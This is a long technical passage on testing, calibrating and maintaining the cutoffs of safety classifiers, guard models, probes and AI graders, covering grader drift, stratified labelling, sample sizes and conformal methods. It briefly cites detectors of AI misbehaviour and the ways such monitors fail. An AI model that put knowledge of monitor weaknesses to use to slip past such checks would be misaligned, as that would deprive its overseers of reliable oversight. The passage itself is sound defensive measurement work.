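When a company tracks its chatbot by an average AI grade, a lower average could mean a worse chatbot or a stricter grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current grader regularly mark a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. Changes to the chatbot can't affect those answers, so a lasting shift in their marks suggests that the grader has changed.

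Li tested a method for detecting a change of grader by switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, which raised average marks by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed answers, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 answers, marked less often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

A new prompt can have a larger effect than a new model. When Li told the grader to mark more strictly, its average mark for the overall quality of summaries fell by 0.23. The old and new marks still correlated at 0.84, but only 26% were identical.

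### Where a new grader matters less

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) is the closest earlier audit to Zhang and Yang's. In most of its tests, the grader picks the better of two answers, so there is no cutoff to misplace. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up clearly improved accuracy on two of the four datasets, but moving between successive MiniMax releases did not reliably raise or lower accuracy.

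Rankings of whole systems also tend to change less than absolute marks when the grader is replaced. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, replacing GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6-sol as the grader lowered most systems' marks on answerable questions. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings of 11 systems was 0.91 on the benchmark's overall measure, but 0.66 on answerable questions alone. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work, found that capable graders agreed on which systems were strong or weak but used different absolute scales, and it advises against mixing their marks in one table.

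Replacing a grader sometimes changes almost none of the verdicts. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade nine models' answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks that GPT-5.4 had already graded, and 99.6% of the verdicts matched. Several of these tasks appear to have short answers that are plainly right or wrong, which leaves a grader little room to be strict or lenient, much less than it has when judging how harmful a reply is.

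## How can a proxy be tested at its cutoff before it is relied on?

A test of a proxy needs labelled cases, which are cases whose true outcome someone has established. They should be new to the proxy and similar to the ones it will score in use. The tester scores them and asks three questions in order:

1. Do more harmful cases still get higher scores?
2. Does the score separate cases, especially near the cutoff?
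3. Does blocking start at the intended boundary?

The question about the boundary comes last because moving the cutoff helps only if the score passes the other two checks. On almost any score, even a random one, a tester can find a cutoff that blocks 5% of harmless cases. Someone who began with that step could mistake a useless score for a repaired one. (Zhang and Yang's audit of graders checks separation before order, which makes little difference, since a failure on either rules out a repair by cutoff alone.)

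### When the order is lost

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained simple toxicity classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. At that AUROC, a cutoff that blocks 5% of harmless comments catches only about 5% of toxic ones. Yet the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored confidence could easily have missed the collapse.

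Sahoo and colleagues simulated a larger drift than they describe. They equate noise of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree, but they added noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates, for a total length of about $0.02\sqrt{896}\approx0.6$. The embeddings have a length of 1, so the turn is about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when they moved every embedding the same distance in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because such a move adds nearly the same amount to every linear score and should hardly change the order. The result with random noise is more believable, but it doesn't establish how often real updates destroy a ranking. In the 18 tests by Shire and Kim, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

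Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reported a second loss of correct ranking, this one without simulation, in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They studied probes on models that process both images and text. The probes had to detect requests that the image makes dangerous, such as asking how to serve a dish when the photograph shows spoiled food. The team trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on another, then swapped the two, using four layers in each of two models.

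Each cutoff was set to block 5% of harmless cases on MSSBench. When the probes were moved to VSCBench, the same cutoffs blocked 55% to 79.5% of harmless cases. Resetting the cutoffs on harmless cases from VSCBench brought the rate back to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 combinations, but the probes then caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of harmful cases, averaged over layers. Even the best cutoff found using the test labels raised this only to between 6.9% and 14.8%, so the misplaced cutoff does not seem to be the only problem.

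Checking AUROC first would have revealed the problem, since it was only 0.48 to 0.67 on the new benchmark. It was probably this low because images alone predict the labels in each benchmark. A probe can therefore learn which photographs go with danger in one collection, but those associations may be useless in another.

Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34.4% to 88.9% of harmful cases, but the top of that range is too high. In MSSBench, 58.5% of the records shared a photograph with a record on the other side of the train-test split. When Zhang and colleagues kept records with the same photograph on the same side, one model's probe caught only 29.9% of harmful cases, down from 88.0%. Test cases that are near copies of training cases can therefore make a proxy look reliable at every step.

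A new cutoff can fail to restore a proxy's performance even when the proxy still ranks cases correctly. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) considers a detector that uses laser scans to find cars and withholds uncertain detections. If wrong detections become more common, no threshold on its uncertainty indicator can keep as many detections while staying within the same error limit.

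### Can the cutoff go where the operator needs it?

Suppose a grader marks replies from 1 to 10, and an operator wants a cutoff that blocks about 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of harmless replies get an 8 or more and 30% get exactly 7, a cutoff of 8 blocks 2% and a cutoff of 7 blocks 32%, with no option in between. Ties usually lower AUROC, but AUROC doesn't show whether they are at the cutoff. A tester can find out by counting how many decisions change when the cutoff moves by one step.

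Sometimes the ties come only from the output format. If a guard model returns just a verdict, the tester can recover a graded score from the probability of the verdict's first word, as *TWGuard* (2026) does, and repeat the count on that score.

### What to report beside a correlation

The most direct test is to measure the share of harmful cases the proxy admits and the share of harmless cases it blocks at the cutoff the operator will use. Each share needs a confidence interval. If 20 of 100 harmful test cases get through, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 12% to 28%.

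AUROC can't replace these figures, as a study of surveillance video shows. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested systems that look for unusual events at ten frames a second, or 36,000 frames an hour. At the threshold that caught 90% of unusual frames, the median across tests was about 32,000 false alarms an hour. Many of those tests moved a system to a new dataset, where its ranking was no better than chance. But when the training and test videos came from the same dataset, the median was still 26,406.

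Average calibration can't replace testing a proxy at its cutoff. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of AI content moderators, purpose-built guard models were better calibrated than general-purpose models, with an average calibration error of 0.13 compared with 0.205. Yet two of the guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, respectively.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the tester should also report the calibration curve near the cutoff. Suppose an operator wants to block posts that are more likely harmful than not and has set the cutoff at 0.5. If 30 of 100 labelled posts scoring between 0.45 and 0.55 are harmful, the risk there is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 39%. The cutoff is therefore too strict, even if the scores are well calibrated elsewhere.

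When harm comes in degrees, the equivalent test is Bland and Altman's plot of differences against level. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example with slightly altered data, in which one rater overestimates low values and underestimates high ones relative to the other. This pattern is clear in the plot of differences but not in an ordinary scatterplot of the same data, and Spearman's correlation is 0.94. For a fixed cutoff, the plot is more useful than the overall limits of agreement because the tester needs to know the difference at the cutoff.

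### Easy cases raise the correlation

Random error in a score does most of its damage close to the cutoff. Suppose true harm is uniform between 0 and 1, and the score equals true harm plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The cutoff and the intended boundary are both 0.5, so there is no distortion. If $v$ is the variance of true harm among the cases tested, Pearson's correlation is

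$$r=\sqrt{\frac{v}{v+0.05^2}}.$$

Over the whole range, $v$ is $1/12\approx0.083$. Among cases with true harm between 0.45 and 0.55, it is $0.1^2/12\approx0.00083$.

| | All cases | True harm from 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.985 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Cases on the wrong side of the cutoff | 4.0% | 31.6% |

The middle band holds a tenth of the cases but produces 79% of the errors. A tester who used only the clearer cases outside the band would find an error rate of 0.9%, but a live system whose cases mostly fell in the band would get nearly a third of them wrong.

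The correlation falls in the middle band because the cases there differ less from one another, as in Bland and Altman's breathing data. The score is no noisier there than elsewhere. The figures worth reporting are the noise of 0.05 and the 31.6% of errors near the cutoff.

### Where to spend a limited number of labels

Labels near the cutoff are the most useful for locating the boundary, but they miss harmful cases that the proxy has scored close to zero, so a sample needs cases from both ranges. For example, a platform with 100,000 posts, a cutoff of 0.5 and enough money for 1,000 labels should label some posts scored near 0.5 and some scored near zero.

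| Score | Posts | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 90,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 6,000 | 300 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2,000 | 300 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.7 and above | 2,000 | 100 | 95 | 1,900 |

To estimate overall rates, the tester weights each labelled post by one divided by its chance of selection. A post scoring below 0.3 had one chance in 300 of being selected, so it counts as 300 posts, while one scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 counts as 20. With these weights, the tester estimates that the system admits 1,500 of 4,600 harmful posts, or 33%, and blocks 900 of 95,400 harmless posts, or 0.9%. Without them, the tester would wrongly report that the system admits 18% of harmful posts and blocks 19% of harmless ones.

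Most of the uncertainty comes from the posts far below the cutoff, where only one of the 300 sampled was harmful. That result is compatible with anywhere from about 8 to 1,660 harmful posts in the whole group. With the other estimates unchanged, the share of harmful posts admitted could be anywhere from 28% to 48%.

The usual formula for estimating the total most precisely allocates labels to each group in proportion to $N\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $N$ is the group's size and $p$ is the share that is harmful. With these figures, 576 of the 1,000 labels would go to the lowest group and 267 to the group just below the cutoff. The tester would still sample the posts just below the cutoff about seven times as densely as those in the lowest group, because there are so few of them. Since $p$ isn't known beforehand, the tester has to guess it from a small pilot sample.

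Pinterest uses a similar design to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which an item's chance of being picked rises with its views and its risk score. A small constant added to the score gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of being picked. Pinterest then reweights the sample, so the estimate doesn't depend on where its cutoffs are.

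*Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski, 2026) explains what goes wrong without such a floor. In that system, a cheap model scores database rows and an expensive one labels some of them. If the cheap model gives low scores to a whole class of rows it should have selected, sampling by score alone misses them and makes the system look better than it is. Sampling only around the current cutoffs is also risky, because a badly placed cutoff keeps the labels in the wrong region, where they can't reveal the mistake.

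How much sampling by score band helps depends on the data. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Estimates of the share of these paragraphs that the classifier caught had a spread of 0.014 with 60 labels from each of ten score bands, compared with 0.034 with random sampling.

Sampling by score can also do worse than random sampling. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) compared several designs for estimating a classifier's error rate. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, sampling by score was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling. Dividing the cases into groups first, then sampling by score within each, raised this to 1.65 times. On images of handwritten digits with 100 labels, this combined method was about nine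 times as efficient as random sampling, but on another set of digits, sampling by score alone did better.

Errors in the labels matter most where harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations found are false. In the example of 100,000 posts, a labeller with a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would be expected to produce about one harmful label among the 300 low-scoring posts even if all were harmless. Since that label stands for 300 posts, an expert should check it. When the labeller's error rates are known, a correction is available:

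$$\theta=\frac{m-f}{r-f},$$

where $\theta$ is the true share of harmful cases, $m$ the measured share, $f$ the share of harmless cases that the labeller wrongly flags and $r$ the share of harmful ones that it catches. With $m=0.19\%$, $f=0.1\%$ and $r=90\%$, the true share is about 0.1%.

### How many cases are enough?

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give formulas for medical scores with a fixed threshold. To estimate the share $q$ of harmful cases caught, a random sample needs

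$$n=\frac{q(1-q)}{SE^2\,\pi}$$

cases, where $\pi$ is the share of all cases that are harmful and $SE$ is the standard error the tester will accept. Whittle and colleagues suggest a 95% interval no wider than 0.1, which means a standard error of about 0.0255. If the proxy catches 90% of harmful cases, this takes 139 of them, and if 2% of cases are harmful, about 6,900 random cases. That width is too generous for a low rate of false alarms. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 harmless cases.

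A test that finds no failures still leaves room for some. If a share $p$ of admitted cases is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 300 admitted cases is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful cases among those admitted is 0.99%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 cases as the minimum for a 1% bound. Finding no harmful cases among 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, gives a bound of 0.57%, and a bound of 0.01% would take about 30,000. The calculation assumes that the cases are roughly independent and represent real use, so 300 rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 300 independent cases.

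The bound applies to the share of admitted cases that are harmful, which can be small even when the proxy misses many of the harmful cases. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the system admits 90 of them along with 9,500 harmless ones. Then 0.9% of the admitted requests are harmful, but the system has admitted 45% of the harmful requests. To bound the share of harmful cases that the system admits, the tester needs to try about 300 harmful cases and find that the system blocks them all.

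For graded harm, the precision needed depends on the slope of the distortion. In the example with the flattened tail, the score near the cutoff rises at one fifth of the proper rate. An error of 0.01 in the score is therefore an error of

$$\frac{0.01}{0.2}=0.05$$

in true harm. With an intended boundary of 0.95, that is the whole range of harmful cases.

Suppose individual scores at the boundary have a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging 96 cases at the boundary estimates the mean score to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. If the mean score rises by only 0.2 per unit of true harm, locating the boundary to within 0.01 of true harm requires estimating the mean score to within 0.002, which takes 2,401 cases. Testers can check whether their planned sample is large enough by estimating this slope early, comparing average scores just below and just above the boundary.

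### A benchmark that tests agreement after correlation

In their review of healthcare studies, Li and colleagues advise readers to interpret correlation and agreement separately. Thirteen of the studies reported correlations between AI graders and experts, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94. *Judge's Verdict* applies this distinction in a two-step test. In that study, 54 AI graders and three people judged whether 1,994 answers matched reference answers.

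A grader first had to reach a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the average human score. It then had to agree with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa no more than one standard deviation below the human average. Thirty-six graders passed the correlation step, but nine of those failed on agreement, including GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728, compared with 0.801 between humans. Only three would have failed if the limit had been 1.96 standard deviations.

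The nine failures among the 36 graders are weaker evidence for a separate agreement test than they seem, because requiring a correlation of 0.825 would have rejected the same nine. Their correlations were between 0.800 and 0.823, while the 27 graders that passed all had at least 0.826. Only the agreement test would catch a grader that marks 0.3 too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45, but this example from the benchmark's description is hypothetical.

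Kappa also measures agreement across all the answers, which were marked 0, 0.5 or 1. A company that accepts only full marks would still have to count how often each grader gives a 1 to an answer that people marked lower.

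## How can a misplaced cutoff be corrected and kept in place?

If a test shows that a proxy ranks cases well but starts blocking at the wrong level of harm, an operator can correct the cutoff in two ways, both of which need labelled cases. The operator can convert the scores to probabilities and block every case whose probability of harm reaches the tolerated risk, or keep the scores as they are and find the cutoff whose measured error meets a target.

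### Setting the cutoff from the costs of errors

Suppose admitting a harmful case costs $A$ and blocking a harmless one costs $B$. For a case that has a probability $p$ of being harmful, admitting it has an expected cost of $pA$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$p>\frac{B}{A+B}.$$

If admitting a harmful case is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block any case with at least a 0.1 probability of harm. The 10% cutoff for ovarian surgery follows the same rule. Only the relative severity of the two errors matters, so the operator has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, but doesn't have to put an absolute value on either error.

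The rule applies to probabilities, and a raw score may be far from the actual probability. On a site where one comment in ten was toxic, a comment with a Perspective score of 0.5 had about a 10% chance of being toxic. An operator who set the cutoff at a score of 0.1 would have blocked comments with only a 1.2% chance of being toxic.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) shows that the best model can depend on how the operator chooses the cutoff. Its example compares two models, the first with an AUROC of 0.79 and the second with 0.67. When the cutoff was set equal to the cost ratio $B/(A+B)$, as if the scores were probabilities, the first model's average loss over all cost ratios was 0.328 and the second's was 0.231. When the cost ratio was used instead to set the share of cases flagged, which only requires the scores to rank cases correctly, the first model's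 loss fell to 0.188 and the second's rose to 0.248. An operator who compared the models only by the first method would have rejected the better-ranking model because of the scale of its scores.

### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling

Isotonic regression converts scores to probabilities, assuming only that risk never falls as the score rises. The table shows the result for six labelled cases, where an outcome of 1 means harmful. The last column gives the result of Platt scaling, a less flexible method.

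| Score | Outcome | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

The procedure for isotonic regression is short:

1. Sort the cases by score and use each outcome as the first estimate of its risk, which gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. Find an estimate that is lower than the one before it. Here the fourth case has 0 and the third has 1.
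3. Replace both with their average, which gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.
4. Repeat until no estimate is lower than the one before it. Here the work is already done.

If the fifth case had been harmless, its 0 would have followed a 0.5, and step 3 would have merged it with the two cases before it into a group with an estimated risk of one third. The procedure produces the sequence closest to the outcomes in squared distance among all sequences that never decrease. It also keeps the average of the outcomes, which is 0.5 in this example.

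Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers, a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}.$$

For the six cases, the best fit has $a\approx7.0$ and $b\approx-3.6$.

The two methods lead to different decisions under the cost rule. When software joins the isotonic estimates with straight lines, as is common, the estimated risk reaches 0.1 at a score of 0.32, so the two lowest cases pass. Platt's curve reaches 0.1 at a score just below 0.2, so the system blocks all six. The isotonic estimate of zero risk for the two lowest cases rests on two harmless outcomes, which are compatible with a true risk as high as 78%. Six cases are far too few for either method, but the same problem arises in a large sample if few labelled cases lie near the cutoff.

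Darmon and colleagues recommend isotonic regression only when the labelled sample is fairly large, since it is more flexible. That flexibility helps when a distortion affects only part of the range, as in the earlier example with the flattened tail, because a single S-curve would smooth over the bend. Beta calibration is a compromise with three adjustable numbers, which let the correction differ between scores near 0 and scores near 1. Li (2026) uses it in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* to combine the votes of many AI graders.

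### Correcting the marks of AI graders

The same methods can convert an AI grader's marks to the scale of a more trusted grader. Landesberg and Narayan used isotonic regression to correct a cheap grader whose raw scores gave confidence intervals that always missed the true average. Their trusted grader was GPT-5, which cost 16 times as much per mark. With GPT-5 marks for only 5% of prompts, the corrected averages put 99% of pairs of chatbot configurations in the right order, at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 mark everything. Across all the settings they tried, the figure was 94%. The new 95% confidence intervals allowed for error in the correction itself, so they contained the reference average about 95% of the time. With 5% of prompts marked by GPT-5, that error made up about 90% of the total variance.

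Landesberg and Narayan fitted the correction to one configuration's replies. To test whether it worked for the others, they checked whether the remaining errors averaged zero in a small sample of reference marks for each. The correction passed for three configurations. For a fourth, which they had told to be unhelpful, it overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test suits averages better than cutoffs, because positive and negative errors cancel out. A correction that is 0.1 too high for half of the replies and 0.1 too low for the other half would pass. An operator with a cutoff should therefore also check the errors among replies that score near it.

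Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, corrected the scores of a jury of three AI graders against those of medical specialists. Ten language models had diagnosed patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, and the jury scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5 for accuracy, reasoning, safety and the quality of the alternatives they listed. The jury was about one point stricter than the specialists on average. Bassett and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic curve for each grader and each criterion, using 330 sets of specialist scores.

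The correction removed the average gap, but it also reduced the difference between the best and worst results from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to marks that were already near 5 and had little room to rise. Averaging probably contributed too. Isotonic regression replaces each jury mark with the specialists' average mark for such cases, and averages are less extreme than single marks.

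The study counts a safety mark of 2 or less as low. Suppose the jury gives ten diagnoses a 2, and specialists would give four of them a 2 and six a 4. The corrected mark for all ten is the specialists' average, 3.2, so none counts as low, although four should. To place a cutoff, it is better to fit the curve to a yes-or-no outcome, whether specialists would give a 2 or less. The curve then gives each diagnosis a 40% risk of a low mark, and the operator can apply the cost rule to that risk.

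*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of correcting graders. Four language models produced 62,621 marks for texts from five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. The study tested each method on the 30% of the data held out from fitting, and 14 methods clearly reduced the error. The median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction, so the methods changed the scale of the marks without making the graders better at telling good texts from bad ones.

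Quantile matching ranked first overall. It gives the grader's marks the same distribution as the human marks. If 20% of the grader's marks are 2 or lower and 20% of human marks are 3 or lower, a 2 becomes a 3. This reduced the typical error by 31%, to 0.53 points. Unlike averaging, it keeps the extreme marks. But a matching distribution doesn't show that the marks are right, since a grader that marked at random could have the same distribution.

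When Subasic and colleagues fitted methods to all of the available labels instead of a tenth of them, the error fell by only 4.3%. The kind of task mattered more than the number of labels. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where the marking criteria differ from item to item, probably because the same mark means different things for different items, so no single curve can correct them all.

### Choosing a cutoff by its measured error

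The second route doesn't require probabilities. Suppose an operator wants to admit at most 5% of harmful cases and has 99 labelled harmful ones to calibrate with. Conformal risk control, a general method for limiting an error rate, chooses the highest cutoff $c$ that satisfies

$$\frac{k(c)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of harmful calibration cases, $k(c)$ the number of them that score below $c$, and $\alpha$ the target. Here $k$ can be at most 4, so the cutoff is the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores.

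If the next harmful case comes from the same source as these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It gets through only if it takes one of the lowest five, which has a 5% chance of happening. This guarantee holds for any proxy, however distorted its scores. But if a proxy ranks cases poorly, the cutoff will be so low that the system also blocks most harmless cases.

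The guarantee holds on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. About one in ten samples of 99 would produce a cutoff that admits more than 8% of harmful cases. A related method, Learn Then Test, instead limits the chance of choosing a cutoff that fails to meet the target. Messoudi and Mansar (2026) used it in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* to limit the share of admitted cases that are harmful, and they call this limit a risk budget.

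The method tests a series of cutoffs in an order fixed in advance. If a cutoff admits $N$ calibration cases and $K$ of them are harmful, the method calculates the chance of seeing $K$ or fewer if the true share were exactly the budget $\alpha$:

$$p=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}.$$

The cutoff passes if this chance is no higher than a level $\delta$, and testing stops at the first failure. The operator can then use any cutoff that passed. The chance that the chosen cutoff exceeds the budget is at most $\delta$. The table gives an invented example with a budget of 5% and a $\delta$ of 10%.

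| Cutoff | Cases admitted | Harmful among them | $p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 0 | 0.05 | Pass |
| 0.2 | 100 | 1 | 0.04 | Pass |
| 0.3 | 140 | 5 | 0.29 | Fail |

The operator should set the cutoff at 0.2. At 0.3, 3.6% of the admitted cases were harmful, which is within the budget, but a true share above 5% could easily produce that figure by chance.

Messoudi and Mansar compared this method with two simpler rules. They tested guard models, rerankers (which judge whether a document is relevant to a query) and several commercial models that return probabilities for yes-or-no questions. They used 47 combinations of model and dataset, each with 250 to 1,051 calibration cases, and tested each combination at six budgets from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings. The table covers the settings in which a rule produced a cutoff that admitted at least one test case.

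| Rule | Settings | Over budget on test data | Average excess (percentage points) | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the cutoff equal to the budget | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Take the most lenient cutoff within budget on the calibration data | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

Setting the cutoff equal to the budget would be safe if the scores were calibrated, because cases that score below 0.05 would then have an average risk below 5%. The second rule uses measured error rates but leaves no margin. The measured rate is usually just within the budget, so the true rate exceeds the budget about half the time.

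The drawback of Learn Then Test's reliability is that it found no acceptable cutoff in 129 of the 282 settings, including 37 of the 47 with a budget of 5%. By the same calculation as for a test that finds no failures, a $\delta$ of 10% requires at least 45 admitted calibration cases for a budget of 5% and 230 for a budget of 1%, even if none of them is harmful. But the method doesn't always choose a stricter cutoff. With a budget of 15% on the WildGuardMix dataset, it raised the share of harmless requests that the commercial model Jev admitted from 68.7% to 96.8%, and 12.8% of all admitted requests were harmful.

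Budgets of this size make sense only where harm is common. Between 44% and 67% of the test cases in the moderation and safety datasets were harmful. On a platform where 2% of posts are harmful, a system could admit every post and still meet a 5% budget. A limit on the share of harmful posts that the system admits is more useful there.

Both guarantees assume that the calibration cases and future cases are random draws from the same source. They no longer hold if users find a new way of phrasing harmful requests that the proxy scores low. *Grounding with Confidence* (2026) describes a system that finds the part of a video that matches a description. Its cutoffs met targets of 80% and 90% correct results on 512 calibration videos, but gave only 71.7% and 86.9% on other videos. It's unclear from the study whether the drop came from chance, a different mix of videos or a change in what the scores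 meant. Like the second rule in the table, these cutoffs had no statistical margin.

### How few labels can be enough?

When only the cutoff is wrong, a correction needs to estimate just one number. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) built probes that detect whether the footage a video model has seen contains the evidence needed to answer a question. On OVO-Bench, an outside benchmark, a probe still ranked clips fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75. But at the old cutoff it classified 99% of clips as sufficient when only 13% were, and its accuracy was 13.8%. Shifting the intercept in Platt's formula, using labels from eight videos, raised accuracy to 86.5%, compared with 86.8% for the best possible cutoff.

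Ben-Ami and colleagues repeated this on 12 test sets. In seven of them, between 13% and 29% of clips were ready, and refitting the cutoff on labels from eight videos closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap between the old cutoff and the best one. In the other five, half of the clips were ready and the old cutoff was already within 0.8 percentage points of the best, so refitting it made accuracy worse.

Even eight videos also provide roughly 750 labelled clips, since OVO-Bench has about 93 scored clips per video, though clips from the same video are not independent. The gain in accuracy is mostly due to how bad the old cutoff was. Calling every clip "not ready" would have been right 86.9% of the time on OVO-Bench, slightly more often than the best cutoff.

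*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a similar pattern when Jev is used to detect AI misbehaviour. Ten labelled items were enough to recover most of the F1 gain from the best cutoff. Much of that gain came from four benchmarks where Jev ranked cases very well (AUROC 0.963) but flagged too few at a cutoff of 0.5. Even with far more labels, on 10 of the 31 benchmarks the fitted cutoff was either no better than flagging everything or worse than the 0.5 cutoff.

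A correction estimated from a small sample adds its own error. Darmon and colleagues prove a version of this for estimates of averages, where a standard adjustment always increases the error of a proxy that was already adequate. An operator with few labels should therefore keep the old cutoff unless the new one does clearly better on labelled cases that weren't used to choose it.

### Keeping the cutoff in place when the version changes

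The simplest protection against a version shift is pinning, continuing to use one dated version of a model after newer ones appear. Pinning works only if the vendor offers dated versions, which Jigsaw didn't for Perspective, and only until the vendor withdraws them. It also doesn't protect against changes in the cases themselves. Its main benefit is that the operator can choose when to switch and can run both versions side by side beforehand.

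To carry the cutoff from one version to the other, the operator has both score an anchor set and matches percentiles. Examination boards use the same technique, called equipercentile equating, when two versions of a test differ in difficulty. If 70% of candidates scored below 60 on last year's paper and 70% of a comparable group score below 54 on this year's, a pass mark of 60 becomes 54. Boards can rarely have the same people sit both papers, so they need comparable groups or some questions that appear in both. Equating is easier for software because both versions can score the same texts.

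If $F_{\text{old}}(s)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ are the shares of the anchor set that each version scores below $s$, the new cutoff is

$$c_{\text{new}}=F_{\text{new}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\text{old}}(c_{\text{old}})\bigr).$$

Suppose the old version scores 900 of 1,000 anchor texts below its cutoff of 0.5, and the new version scores 900 of them below 0.35. Moving the cutoff to 0.35 keeps the number of blocked anchor texts at 100. If the new version ranks the texts in the same order, they are the same 100. If only 70 are the same, the two versions classify 60 texts differently, and someone has to read those to find out which version is right.

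Percentile matching needs no labels, but it preserves any mistake in the old cutoff. Operators who have labels for the anchor set can instead refit the probability curve or choose a new cutoff by its measured error. The choice of anchors matters either way. Stored harmless prompts restored the false-positive rate of frozen probes, but a narrow set of anchors gave a poor conversion between AI graders. Errors can also build up over several updates because each conversion starts from the last one, so the cutoff is worth checking against fresh labels from time to time.

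### When a fixed percentile fails

The percentiles in this method come from a fixed set of texts, so the new cutoff doesn't move once the operator has found it. If the operator instead blocks a fixed percentage of live traffic, the cutoff moves with the traffic. The table shows the effect on a platform with 100,000 posts that always blocks the highest-scoring 1%, if scores follow the same two bell curves as in the example for frozen probes.

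| Harmful posts | Cutoff | Harmful posts admitted | Harmless posts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.38 | 54 (27%) | 854 |
| 1,000 | 2.67 | 372 (37%) | 372 |
| 3,000 | 3.46 | 2,027 (68%) | 27 |

When harmful posts become three times as common, more than five times as many get through. If the operator had left the cutoff at 2.67, the system would have blocked about 2,250 posts and let through only 1,116 harmful ones. When harmful posts become rare, most of the blocked posts are harmless.

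A percentile cutoff can work if the operator knows the new share of harmful cases and adjusts for it. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) tested models that detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. Setting the cutoff from the known share of pneumonia cases in the test set raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy children, from 0.787 to 0.863. The best cutoff would have given 0.870. In live use nobody knows this share, but an operator can estimate it by labelling a weighted sample of cases, as Pinterest does.

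The same study found that correcting the probabilities hardly helped when the correction was fitted to data from before the shift. Temperature scaling, a version of Platt's method with a slope but no intercept, reduced the average calibration error only from 0.172 to 0.169 and increased it in 9 of 26 runs. Without an intercept, it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't move any case across a cutoff of 0.5.

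### Lost order and lost resolution

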